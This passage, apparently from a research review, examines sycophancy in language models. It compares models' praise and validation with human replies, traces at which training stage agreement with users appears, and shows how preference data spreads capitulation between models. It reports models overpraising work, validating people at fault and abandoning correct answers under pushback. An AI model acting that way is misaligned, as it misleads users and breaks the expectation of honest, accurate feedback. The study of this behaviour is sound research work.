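Asking for an opinion raised the rate of excess praise in every model. The overall rate should lie midway between the last two columns, and for three of the models it does. GPT-5.4's midpoint is about 11%, which doesn't match its overall rate, so one of its figures may be wrong. It also isn't clear whether Claude or GPT-5.4 overpraises less, because the human labels show slightly more excess praise from Claude (18.6% against 17.0%).

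The subject made a much larger difference. Claude's rate was 41.9% when users submitted moral reasoning and 0.3% when they answered chemistry questions. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek 67.7%. In the human labels, Claude's gap was smaller but still large, at 29.6% for moral reasoning and 5.7% for chemistry. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that models overpraise more where the standards for good work are less clear. The form of the contributions may also matter, because the chemistry users only picked an answer from a list, which left little to praise, while the moral reasoning users wrote out an argument.

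Much of the excess consisted of calling ordinary contributions insightful, nuanced or original. Models also adjusted their praise too little to what each case warranted. In the tenth of cases that warranted the least praise, GPT-5.4 gave 0.43 on average where the formula allowed 0.04. In the tenth that warranted the most, it gave 1.87 where the formula allowed 8.12 (summed over the three types of praise). The second gap is hard to interpret because the annotators never judged whether a reply contained too little praise, so their labels provide little evidence of how high the allowance should go.

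SyPr can show that models overpraise by the annotators' standards, but not whether they praise more than people do, because the study has no human replies to the same contributions. People, too, tend to call each other's arguments thoughtful, and we don't know how often a human reader would have overpraised the same moral reasoning.

### Validation compared with human replies

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, compared models with people. ELEPHANT is the benchmark of advice that Yang and colleagues used, and it applies the idea of "face" from politeness theory to models' replies. Its main set consists of 3,027 requests for personal advice that earlier studies had collected along with human answers. Cheng and colleagues put these requests to 11 assistants and had GPT-4o label every reply, human or not, for three behaviours:

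- Validation: the reply affirms the user's feelings or perspective.
- Indirectness: it hedges or offers vague suggestions where it could give clear guidance.
- Acceptance of framing: it takes over the user's assumptions without questioning them.

For each behaviour, the score is the average difference between the model and the human replies:

$$S = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl(s_{\text{model}}(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p)\bigr)$$

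Here $P$ is the set of requests, and $s$ is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0.5 means the model shows the behaviour in 50 more replies per 100 than people do. A second set contains 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum judged the poster to be at fault.

| Behaviour | People, general advice | Models, general advice | Models' excess on posts by people at fault |
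|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 22% | 72% | 50 points |
| Indirectness | 21% | 84% | 57 points |
| Acceptance of framing | 60% | 88% | 34 points |

When asked for general advice, all 11 models validated users more often than people did, by 29 points (Qwen2.5 7B) to 59 points (Llama 3 8B). GPT-5, which OpenAI said it had trained to be less sycophantic, exceeded the human rate by 44 points. A version of GPT-4o from before the April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery, exceeded it by 56 points.

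These figures are the best available test of whether models simply copy the encouragement in human writing. If models had learned to answer requests for advice from people like these, and reproduced their habits exactly, they would validate users about 22% of the time. The observed rate was 72%, and the way the software picks tokens doesn't explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues ran the open-weight models at a temperature of 0.6, which would lower the rate to about 11% if a reply depended on a single choice between validating (22%) and not validating (78%). Something other than copying these people must therefore have raised the rate.

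The models could still have copied people other than forum users. Therapists, helpline volunteers and customer service staff validate feelings as part of their jobs, and the people who write example answers for assistants may do so too. A model that had learned to answer like a counsellor would far exceed the forum rate without validating more than counsellors do. Ruling this out would require human replies from those settings, scored in the same way. Testing successive checkpoints of one model, as Yang and colleagues did, can at least show when the excess appears.

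Labeling whole replies may also make the gap look larger than it is. GPT-4o marks each reply as validating or not, and a long reply has more room for a sympathetic sentence. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues print, people often answer in a sentence or two, while the models open with sympathy and then list suggestions. A rate per sentence would show how much of the gap comes from length. The labels themselves seem sound, since GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time, and other models gave similar scores.

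The posts by people at fault are a weaker test than the general requests. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had condemned and used the top-voted comment as the human reply, so the human rate of validation was bound to be low. Cheng and colleagues note in the 2025 version that critics have called the forum both too lenient and too harsh, and that close friends might advise differently from strangers. Despite the low human rate, Gemini 1.5 Flash validated these posters about as often as people did, and it accepted their framing 21 percentage points less often. On general advice, it validated users 52 percentage points more often than people did. Training on human text therefore does not inevitably produce heavy validation, and how much a model validates can depend on what the user asks.

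Users may also get different answers in a chat app than researchers get through a programming interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) set out to measure this difference with posts from ELEPHANT.

### Agreeing with both sides

A model that excuses a poster whom the forum condemned may have different moral standards from the forum. To separate this from sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other party's point of view. A model with consistent standards should side with the same person, whoever tells the story. When the researchers required a one-word verdict, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs on average. Rates ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini to 68% for Llama 3 8B.

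Cheng and colleagues write that people would support only one side, whatever their values, but they didn't test this. Someone who hears only the wrongdoer's version may well sympathize with him, and might have sympathized with the other party if they had heard her version first. The 48% shows that models are inconsistent, but without a human rate for the same pairs, it doesn't show that they are more inconsistent than people.

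*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week course project by Wang, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out what the wrongdoer did, a model that clears him has made a reasonable judgement. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 points, but it remained substantial. DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, cleared both sides in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3.

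### Feedback on student work

Education should be a good place to compare how teachers and models praise, because both can give feedback on the same piece of work. But most comparisons are about how useful the feedback is, and they don't show that models flatter students more than teachers do.

Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, had OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants comment on 90 answers from an introductory programming course, in which students had to explain in plain English what a piece of code did. Three researchers scored the comments on five criteria, including acknowledging the correct parts of the answer, pointing out at least one flaw if there was one, and using a suitable tone. The model had the higher average score, although one assistant often wrote the best comment.

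A high score for acknowledging what a student got right is not a sign of flattery, because such acknowledgment is accurate encouragement. But none of the five criteria directly penalizes excessive praise, so a comment that called a half-correct answer brilliant could score well if it also identified the correct half and the mistake.

Chen and colleagues also review earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. Steiss and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 with 16 trained educators on 200 school essays. The educators scored slightly higher for both supportive tone and accuracy. Scarlatos and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 nearly perfect marks on every criterion, including positive tone, but GPT-4 was also the main judge. In a study by Estévez-Ayres and colleagues (2025), GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 looked for three kinds of error in 52 student programs, 35 of which had none. The models showed the opposite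 of false encouragement. They caught nearly all the real errors, but even in the best case, more than half of the errors they reported did not exist.

Most of these tests used older models, and programming answers are usually right or wrong. Their results fit those from SyPr, in which models rarely overpraised answers to chemistry questions. Models may overpraise poems, personal statements or business ideas more often, but none of these studies compared them with human teachers on such work.

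Models also tend to rate feedback more favorably than people do. When o1 scored the comments on the programming answers, it rated its own comments higher than the researchers did. Koutcheme and colleagues (2024), also cited by Chen and colleagues, found that GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's programming feedback more favorably than human experts did. If developers use such a model to choose training examples, the next model could inherit this tendency.

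Sometimes a model is encouraging because its instructions tell it to be. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) studied GPT-4's comments on a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. The teaching platform's standing instructions told the model to "consistently use positive, motivating language". About 7% of the 2,389 comments contained errors, even though the model had the correct solutions. The researchers didn't compare the comments with human ones. A warm tone on such a platform is weak evidence of what the model learned from human writing, because the operator asked for it.

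### A beginner's weak first draft

The hardest case is weak work by someone who could not have done much better. Suppose a man who has never written fiction shows an assistant his first short story. The dialogue is lively, but the plot makes no sense and most of the descriptions are clichés.

Suppose a man shows an assistant his first short story, which has convincing dialogue but isn't ready to publish. Telling him "The dialogue sounds like real people talking" is kind and true. Telling him "This is ready to send to a magazine" is false and could lead him to waste months on submissions. "This is a good start" is harder to judge because it may be true of a first attempt but false compared with the stories that magazines publish, and he may not know which comparison the assistant means. The assistant could avoid this ambiguity by saying "This is good for a first story, but a magazine would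 probably reject it." Mentioning only the dialogue could also mislead him, even if the praise is true. DePaulo and Bell's participants did much the same when they discussed paintings with the artists who made them.

SyPr doesn't settle whether praise is true, because it bases warranted praise only on how a contribution compares with what we expected of the user. If we expect a story with a quality of 0.2 from a beginner and get one, the warranted praise is 0.67. It is also 0.67 for an expert whose story has a quality of 0.9 when we expected 0.9. An assistant could therefore call the beginner's story excellent, with a praise strength of 0.6, and the praise wouldn't count as excessive.

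Research on teaching gives some guidance on which praise helps. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Carol Dweck and others that link praise for effort or method to greater persistence, and praise for a person's qualities to a sense of worth that depends on success. Herklotz and colleagues used Hattie and Timperley's (2007) model of feedback, in which comments about the student as a person are rarely effective. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education* (Agostini and Picasso, 2026) uses a scheme that separates general appreciation from recognition of progress. Recognition of progress, such as "The plot is much clearer than in your last version", can be accurate encouragement even when the story is weak, but only if the assistant has seen the last version.

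Who decides what counts as too much encouragement varies. In SyPr, two of its authors decided, and in ELEPHANT's second set, Reddit users did. On a teaching platform, it may be the company that wrote the instructions. The user also has some claim to decide, since he knows whether he is writing for fun or hoping to publish. He can reasonably ask for gentle criticism, but his preferences don't change how strong the plot is. One workable rule would let him choose the tone and how much criticism he gets at once, while the assistant's overall judgement of the story stays the same.

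Cultures differ in how often and how strongly people praise, and in whether they praise effort or results, according to research cited by Vennemeyer and colleagues. A reply that sounds warm to an American beginner might sound insincere to someone who grew up with little praise. SyPr's constants could be refitted with labels from other countries, but the current ones reflect the authors' judgement, and both outside teachers were American. ELEPHANT's main tests cover only English, and Cheng and colleagues note that indirect advice is ordinary politeness in some cultures.

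These differences could also help test inheritance. GPT-4o hedges more in Japanese than in English, as people do, and its praise might also follow local habits. One could give a model the same weak story in several languages and compare its comments with those of native speakers. If the model gave more praise in the languages where native speakers did, that would support inheritance. If its praise was equally lavish in all of them, a training reward that favors praise in every language would be the more likely source.

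## At which training stage agreement with the user appears

Early studies disagreed about whether base models side with users, as Yao and colleagues recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already echoed opinions stated in the prompt, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) found agreement in base versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters or more. This agreement grew with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further. But OpenAI's base models showed little or no agreement when the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) reran one of Perez's tests on them. Many researchers blamed preference training, since raters often favor replies that match a user's views.

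Agreement means something different for a base model. One of Perez's questions introduces Mark, a language researcher who rejects the claim that research on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track. It then asks whether "you" agree with nearly the same claim. An assistant that answers "Disagree" has sided with another person. A base model has no assistant role and only continues the text. If it continues in Mark's voice, it would probably repeat his opinion. A high agreement score can therefore come from predicting that a writer will be consistent.

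### Scores at each checkpoint

Yang and colleagues ran three tests on the released checkpoints of three open models. On Perez's set of opinion questions, a score of 50% would be neutral. SycEval measures how often a model switches to a wrong answer after its correct answer to a school mathematics or medical question is disputed. ELEPHANT is the advice benchmark that includes human replies for comparison. All figures are percentages, and higher figures mean more sycophancy.

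| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
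| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

On ELEPHANT, nearly all of the increase came between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. SmolLM3's score, for example, rose from 41.2% to 76.6%, and preference training then lowered it slightly. In all nine rows, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

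Some individual measures changed more than the averages. The ELEPHANT score combines four measures but excludes how indirect a model is with people whom the forum judged to be at fault. Preference training raised this indirectness from 66% to 84% in OLMo 3 and from 67% to 83% in Tülu 3. OLMo 3 also validated these people more often (up 14 points) but accepted their framing less often (down 17 points). Preference training seems to have made OLMo 3 more sympathetic and vaguer, but also more likely to question the user's assumptions.

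Other training stages also affect agreement with the user. Before SFT, SmolLM3 went through mid-training, which is further training on a smaller, selected mix of text. By the end of that stage, its agreement with users' opinions had reached 96%. Its SycEval score rose from 24.5% after mid-training to 53.4% after SFT, so SFT looks like a setback from the mid-training checkpoint, even though it looks like an improvement over the base model. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with opinions (11.7 points) came in the final stage, reinforcement learning after preference training.

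### Base models and people answering the same requests

ELEPHANT allows the comparison that a claim of inheritance needs, because people answered the same requests for advice. By Yang and colleagues' scoring, 19% of the human replies validated the user. These are the models' rates, in percent:

| Model | Base, all replies | Base, coherent replies | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 22.0 | 36.9 | 80.0 |
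| OLMo 3 | 26.4 | 47.1 | 83.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 29.9 | 43.9 | 64.9 |

Base models validated users more often than people did, but the size of the gap depends on which replies are counted. Across all replies, the gap was slight and SFT produced most of the excess, as one would expect if pretraining copied roughly the human rate and SFT then amplified it. But many of the base models' replies looped or wandered off the subject. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to pick out the coherent ones, which made up 31% to 48% of replies to these requests. Among those, base models exceeded the human rate by 18 to 28 percentage points, which is 29% to 54% of the excess after SFT, depending on the model.

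The true figure probably lies between the two. A reply that repeats one phrase is unlikely to validate anyone, so counting it lowers the rate artificially. But the filter also required replies to address the user's situation, which may have favored sympathetic ones, and the human replies didn't have to pass it. SFT raised the rate a lot by either figure, and the pattern is clearer for people at fault. Human replies validated them 7% of the time, the base models' coherent replies 14% to 20%, and the SFT checkpoints 56% to 74%.

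Base models already accept the user's framing. They did so in more than 90% of their coherent replies, while people did so in 63% of their replies to the general requests. A model that continues a text will usually take the text's assumptions as given, so next-token prediction could produce this behavior even without flattery in the training text.

Some tests don't work on base models. When Yang and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict on each version of a quarrel, OLMo 3's base model cleared both narrators in 98.6% of pairs and SmolLM3's in 0.1%. They attribute both results to the models giving almost the same verdict whatever the post said.

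### Which training texts resemble agreement

Yang and colleagues also looked for the training texts that might teach agreement. They used activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a text:

1. They ran 450 opinion questions through the final model twice, once with the answer that matched the user's opinion and once with the other answer. The average difference between the activations gave them a "sycophancy direction".
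2. They added this direction to the model's activations while it answered 20 new prompts, such as one from a teacher who had told a class that blood is blue inside the body. A judge model's sycophancy score, out of 100, rose by about 27 points for SmolLM3 and 20 for Tülu 3, but by less than one for OLMo 3.
3. They ran samples of the training data through the model and measured how far the activations pointed in this direction.

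The score of a text $x$ is

$$s(x) = \bigl(\bar a(x) - \mu\bigr)\cdot \hat v$$

where $\bar a(x)$ is the text's average activation, $\mu$ is the average over all the sampled training data, and $\hat v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. A text that scores zero is typical of the data.

| Model | Pretraining | Mid-training | SFT | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | −0.069 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
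| OLMo 3 | −0.077 | −0.021 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| Tülu 3 | −0.034 | – | 0.014 | 0.001 |

Pretraining text scored lowest in every case. However, Tülu 3 is built on Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta hasn't released, so the researchers used public web and mathematics text instead. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets.

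These scores are a rough guide at best. The highest-scoring dataset for Tülu 3 contains mathematics problems about invented characters. A typical problem is to work out what Mr. Johnson will pay to take his three children to the pool, which involves no agreement with anyone. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring texts tend to contain named people and words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction seems to reflect a cheerful, personal tone as well as agreement.

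The low score of pretraining text is especially hard to interpret because the researchers scored plain documents from pretraining but assistants' replies from the later stages. Subtracting the same average from every score can't remove a general difference between the two. Pretraining data is also so large that flattering exchanges in it could outnumber all the SFT examples even if they were rare. The comparison between SFT and preference data is safer, since both consist of replies.

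### When models write the training data

Yang and colleagues warn that models which had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data for these three families. The jumps at the SFT stage therefore may not show that the trained models copied human demonstrators.

A model's checkpoints can show when it acquired a habit, but not where the habit came from. Suppose raters reward one model for complimenting users, and another developer trains a second model on the first one's answers. If the second model starts complimenting users during supervised fine-tuning, its checkpoints would place the habit at that stage, although it began with the first model's raters.

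As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored the Stanford Human Preferences data, a collection of replies that people wrote on Reddit. It scored lower than both the SFT and the preference data for all three models. This suggests that the model-written replies are more flattering than human ones, though the same doubts about the score apply. A better test would fine-tune two copies of a base model on the same prompts, one with answers written by people and the other with answers written by an assistant.

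A habit of agreeing with the user can also pass between models through replies that look neutral. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model had answered correctly. They used 11 challenges, including "Are you sure?" and "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong", none of which named another answer. OLMo 3 gave up 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO.

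About half of OLMo 3's DPO data consists of pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred reply and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. Given the same challenges, the large model gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on these pairs alone, it gave up 35% of its answers. When they swapped the labels to make the small model's replies the preferred ones, it gave up 0.6%.

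DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, so a model learns whatever distinguishes the two writers. Blank and colleagues summarize the difference between the writers as

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ is how often the writer of the preferred replies gives up correct answers, and $s_R$ is how often the writer of the rejected replies does. Among 15 models trained on pairs from different writers, this number accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained model capitulated.

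The habit hardly shows in the text of the replies. A search of the whole DPO dataset found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and the model didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. When only one of two replies accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred reply just 10.6% of the time, so the data, if anything, discouraged open agreement. Removing the 60,000 pairs whose activations best matched the change in behavior didn't reduce capitulation.

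No human rater chose between the two Qwen models' replies, so OLMo 3 learned this part of its tendency to give in to users from another model, not from anything people wrote or preferred at that stage. Qwen3-32B may have originally learned the tendency from people, but the experiment didn't test that.

### How far a claim moves a model

The studies so far count how often a model changes its answer. Yao and colleagues argue that this rate mixes up two things, namely how much a claim influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer before. To separate them, they use multiple-choice questions and read off the probability of each option just before the model answers. If $\hat a$ is the model's own answer and $x$ is the option that the user suggests, the gap is

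$$\text{gap} = \log p(\hat a) - \log p(x)$$

and the push is the gap without the suggestion minus the gap with it. A flip is a change of answer to $x$, which can happen only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to its own answer and 20% to the suggested one. The gap in log-probability is $\ln(80/20) = 1.39$. On another question, it assigns 95% to its own answer and 1% to the suggested one, a gap of $\ln(95/1) = 4.55$. The user now writes "I think the answer is B", which shifts the gap by 1.5 toward B in both cases.

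| | Gap before | Push | Gap after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer at 80% | 1.39 | 1.5 | −0.11 | Flips |
| Own answer at 95% | 4.55 | 1.5 | 3.05 | Stays |

In the first case, the suggested answer is slightly ahead, at 53%. In the second, the model still favors its own answer by about 21 to 1. Counting flips would classify the model as sycophantic on the first question and robust on the second, even though the suggestion moved it equally far on both.

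Yao and colleagues compared base models with their later-trained versions in OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Later training increased the typical lead of a model's first-choice answer over its second by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy mostly changed little. When a suggestion appeared before the question, the assistants with larger leads changed their answers less often than their base models did, but the suggestion shifted their preferences at least as much. The larger leads made these assistants look independent, and would also make them less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user was right.

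### Deference to sources in base models

The researchers also varied who made the claim and how. A suggestion might come from a professor who specializes in the topic, a stranger in the next seat, a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", or the user. They then picked ten comparisons, such as whether the professor changes the model's answers more than the unreliable stranger does, and checked whether each comparison came out in the same direction for a base model and its finished assistant. It did in 196 of 200 cases across five lineages and four sets of questions.

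Pretraining text is the obvious source of this ranking. When someone quotes a specialist in ordinary writing, the rest of the text often treats the specialist as right, so a model that predicts text well should give such claims more weight. Consistent with this link to human usage, a professor or stranger who "said" the answer was B moved the models more than one who "insisted" on it, and writers often use "insisted" for claims they doubt. By contrast, a user who wrote "I insist the answer is B" moved them more than one who wrote that it might be B.

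The 196 cases are weaker evidence than 196 independent results would be, because the same ten comparisons recur throughout and Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 share a base model. They also show only the direction of each effect, not its size. In base models, the unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as a sentence that only mentioned an option ("One of the listed options is B"), while the professor's claim shifted the log-odds by about one unit more than a mention did. Later training increased this difference to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama family. Base models seem to inherit a preference for the professor's claim, which some developers' later training amplifies.

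Across all the checkpoints, merely mentioning an answer had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. So a base model that moves towards B after reading "I think the answer is B" may be responding partly to the mention of B.

### Giving in after an objection

The results change when the user objects after the model has answered. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Yao and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by how firmly each model held its answer. Base models gave up at most 20% of their answers in every group, except that Qwen2.5 gave up more in its two least firm groups. The finished assistants gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

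The tendency to agree with the user was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the Tülu 3 lineage, the SFT checkpoint gave in most often, and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at every stage, so preference training can raise or lower it.

Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user's second message was "I think the answer is B", the models that had been through later training changed their answers on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers at every stage after the base model. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up a firm answer less readily than a less firm one. The finished version of Qwen2.5 did behave that way, changing nearly all of its least firm answers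 but only about a quarter of its firmest.

If the base models' resistance is real, capitulation in conversation is unlikely to be inherited from pretraining text. But the base models may have kept their answers simply through repetition, since a text that contains the answer "C" is likely to repeat it when the same question returns. Llama 3.1's base model showed signs of this kind of mechanical behavior. When the user named an alternative, it switched about half the time, however firmly it had held its answer. The researchers excluded OLMo-2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter after the second message.

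### Why the measurements conflict

Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers on SycEval, more than their SFT versions did. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their correct answers. Several differences between the tests help explain the conflicting results.

When a model was right, the user in SycEval always objected by proposing a wrong answer. In the mildest version, the user simply stated that answer. In the others, the user claimed to be an expert, gave an invented explanation, or cited an invented paper with an abstract. An objection with apparent evidence is much stronger than "Are you sure?", and even a careful person might change their answer if shown a published study.

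Half of the SycEval trials also put the claim before the question in a new prompt, which contained no earlier answer for the model to abandon. Those trials test deference to a claim, which Yao and colleagues also found in base models. In the other half, the text given to base models ended with "Revised Answer:", a heading usually followed by a different answer. The models with a chat template didn't see that heading.

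The base models also adopted correct claims nearly as often as false ones. When they had answered wrongly and the objection included the right answer, they switched to it 65% to 73% of the time. This looks more like copying whatever answer was in the prompt than a tendency to please the user.

SFT then changed the two subjects in opposite directions:

| Model | Mathematics, base | Mathematics, after SFT | Medicine, base | Medicine, after SFT |
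|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.6 | 37.0 | 66.1 | 86.0 |
| OLMo 3 | 76.8 | 46.9 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.6 | 27.6 | 61.2 | 79.6 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers that the models abandoned, and only OLMo 3's change on medicine is within the margin of error. The fall in capitulation came entirely from mathematics. A larger gap could explain it. After SFT, the models were also less willing to accept correct answers in mathematics (SmolLM3's rate fell from 84% to 48%), which would fit with their becoming firmer in general. But the problems that a better model still gets wrong may be harder to correct, so this drop isn't clear evidence of greater firmness.

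Differences in wording can't explain everything. Yao and colleagues report that *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up about half of their answers after a bare challenge, far more than they saw in their own tests of models twice the size. Small models may keep their answers less firmly, but Yao and colleagues tested none below 7 billion parameters, and between 7 and 72 billion, size made little difference to how firmly base models kept their answers.

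The same paper examined attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another, in Gemma-3. While the model wrote its second answer, the heads most strongly linked to sycophancy focused on the later part of the conversation, whereas those least linked to it spread their attention more evenly. A model that attends mainly to the latest messages could give the user's objection too much weight and capitulate, but this finding doesn't show when in training it learned to do so.

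A harder conflict concerns claims placed in the prompt. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested base and finished versions of five models, four of which Yao and colleagues had also used. It tried seven misleading cues, including a suggested answer, an irrelevant argument, worked examples with wrong labels and an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model. It counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cue's answer with it.

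Four of the five base models produced 0.2% to 4% as many flips as their finished versions. Llama 3.1's base model flipped 11 times, and its finished version about 5,950 times. OLMo-2's flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the largest change between any two of its checkpoints. Gupta and colleagues conclude that later training largely shapes how readily models flip. But Yao and colleagues found that some of these base models flipped more than their finished versions when a user suggested an answer.

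The prompts may account for the difference. Yao and colleagues ended theirs with "Answer:", after which a letter naturally follows. Gupta and colleagues asked for a single letter and compared the probabilities of the letters A to P at the end of the prompt, even if the base model was more likely to continue with something else. A base model that tends to choose the same letter whatever the question would rarely change its answer in such a test, just as OLMo 3's base model gave the same verdict on nearly every quarrel. This is only a guess, and the letters each base model chose without a cue would show whether it is right.

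Gupta and colleagues tested whether a base model's activations on a prompt could predict if the finished model would switch its answer. They compared prompts with and without the cue to account for some questions being harder. Including the cue noticeably improved the predictions when it suggested an answer, but hardly at all for other kinds of cue, such as irrelevant arguments and mislabeled examples. So a base model's activations seem to reflect a user's suggestion even when the model doesn't follow it, which partly reconciles the two studies.

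Qwen2.5 is the exception, since its base model flipped about 50% more often than the finished model. Its developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter some of its pretraining data and write some of it. That could have given the base model an assistant's habits before it was trained as one. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this, but it is a good reason not to assume that every base model learned only from human text.

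Yang and colleagues tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints as Blank and colleagues but reached a different view of DPO. After DPO, capitulation rose by 3 points on SycEval and by 20 under Blank's milder challenges. An objection strong enough to overturn most answers at both checkpoints leaves little room for a difference to show, so a test with milder objections is more sensitive to what DPO changed.

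| Study | Pressure on the model | Base models | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Names a wrong answer, often with invented support | Abandon 59–78% | Abandon 43–68% |
| Yao and colleagues | Objects without naming an answer | Mostly abandon 20% or less | Abandon over half of the loosest answers, 6–52% of the firmest |
| *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* | Objects without naming an answer | Abandon about half | – |
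| Gupta and colleagues | Puts a misleading cue in the prompt | Almost never flip, except Qwen2.5 | Flip often |
| Blank and colleagues | Objects without naming an answer | Not tested | OLMo 3 abandons 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO |

The studies agree most about supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Yao et al. and Gupta et al. used different cues, and both found a large increase in susceptibility by the end of SFT. The evidence about base models is weaker because their scores depend heavily on how the researchers phrase the prompt.

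### Changing the training on purpose

Comparing checkpoints can show that a habit appeared during a training stage, but developers change many things at each stage, so experiments that change one thing are more informative about causes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report one such result in the title of their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Developers can therefore increase agreement without training for it directly. One possible reason is that people who want to be kind often avoid contradicting each other, as DePaulo and Bell's participants did with the artists. A model that has learned from text to associate kindness with agreement might become more agreeable when training makes it warmer, even if nobody rewards agreement.

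Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in OLMo 3's activations that correspond to character traits, and found that one for sycophancy had appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining and was still present in the finished assistant. This is the best evidence that pretraining supplies something that later training uses. However, a model has to represent the difference between a flatterer and a critic to predict dialogue in a novel, and it can do this without flattering anyone. The early direction shows that the model had the concept of sycophancy, while the tests of behavior suggest that it behaved sycophantically much more after SFT.

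Swapping data between models tests more directly which stage is responsible. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data of two pretrained models, each model mostly kept its cognitive biases, such as framing effects. Blank and colleagues ran a similar test for capitulation. Tülu 3's own preference data had slightly lowered its capitulation rate, but training its SFT checkpoint on OLMo 3's preference data more than doubled the rate, as it had in OLMo 3. The rate also more than doubled when they kept Tülu 3's prompts but had the two Qwen models write new replies. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 have different pretraining, so in this case capitulation depended on the preference data.

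## What human ratings and automated judges reward

The ratings that developers use in preference training are a second kind of human data, with their own biases. Researchers saw one of these, a tendency to praise poor performance, years before developers trained chatbots on ratings. In a method called TAMER, a person watches a program act and gives it positive or negative feedback. The program learns to predict this feedback and chooses the actions that it predicts will get the most positive response. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) recounts an experiment by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in which people trained such a program to play Tetris. The program played terribly, but 17% of the participants kept giving it positive feedback.

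Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, use the term "reward positivity" for how positive a trainer's feedback is overall. Feedback that is too positive can teach a program to avoid finishing its task. Suppose a trainer gives one point for nearly every move. A robot that reaches its goal in five moves collects about five points and stops, while one that goes in circles collects points forever.

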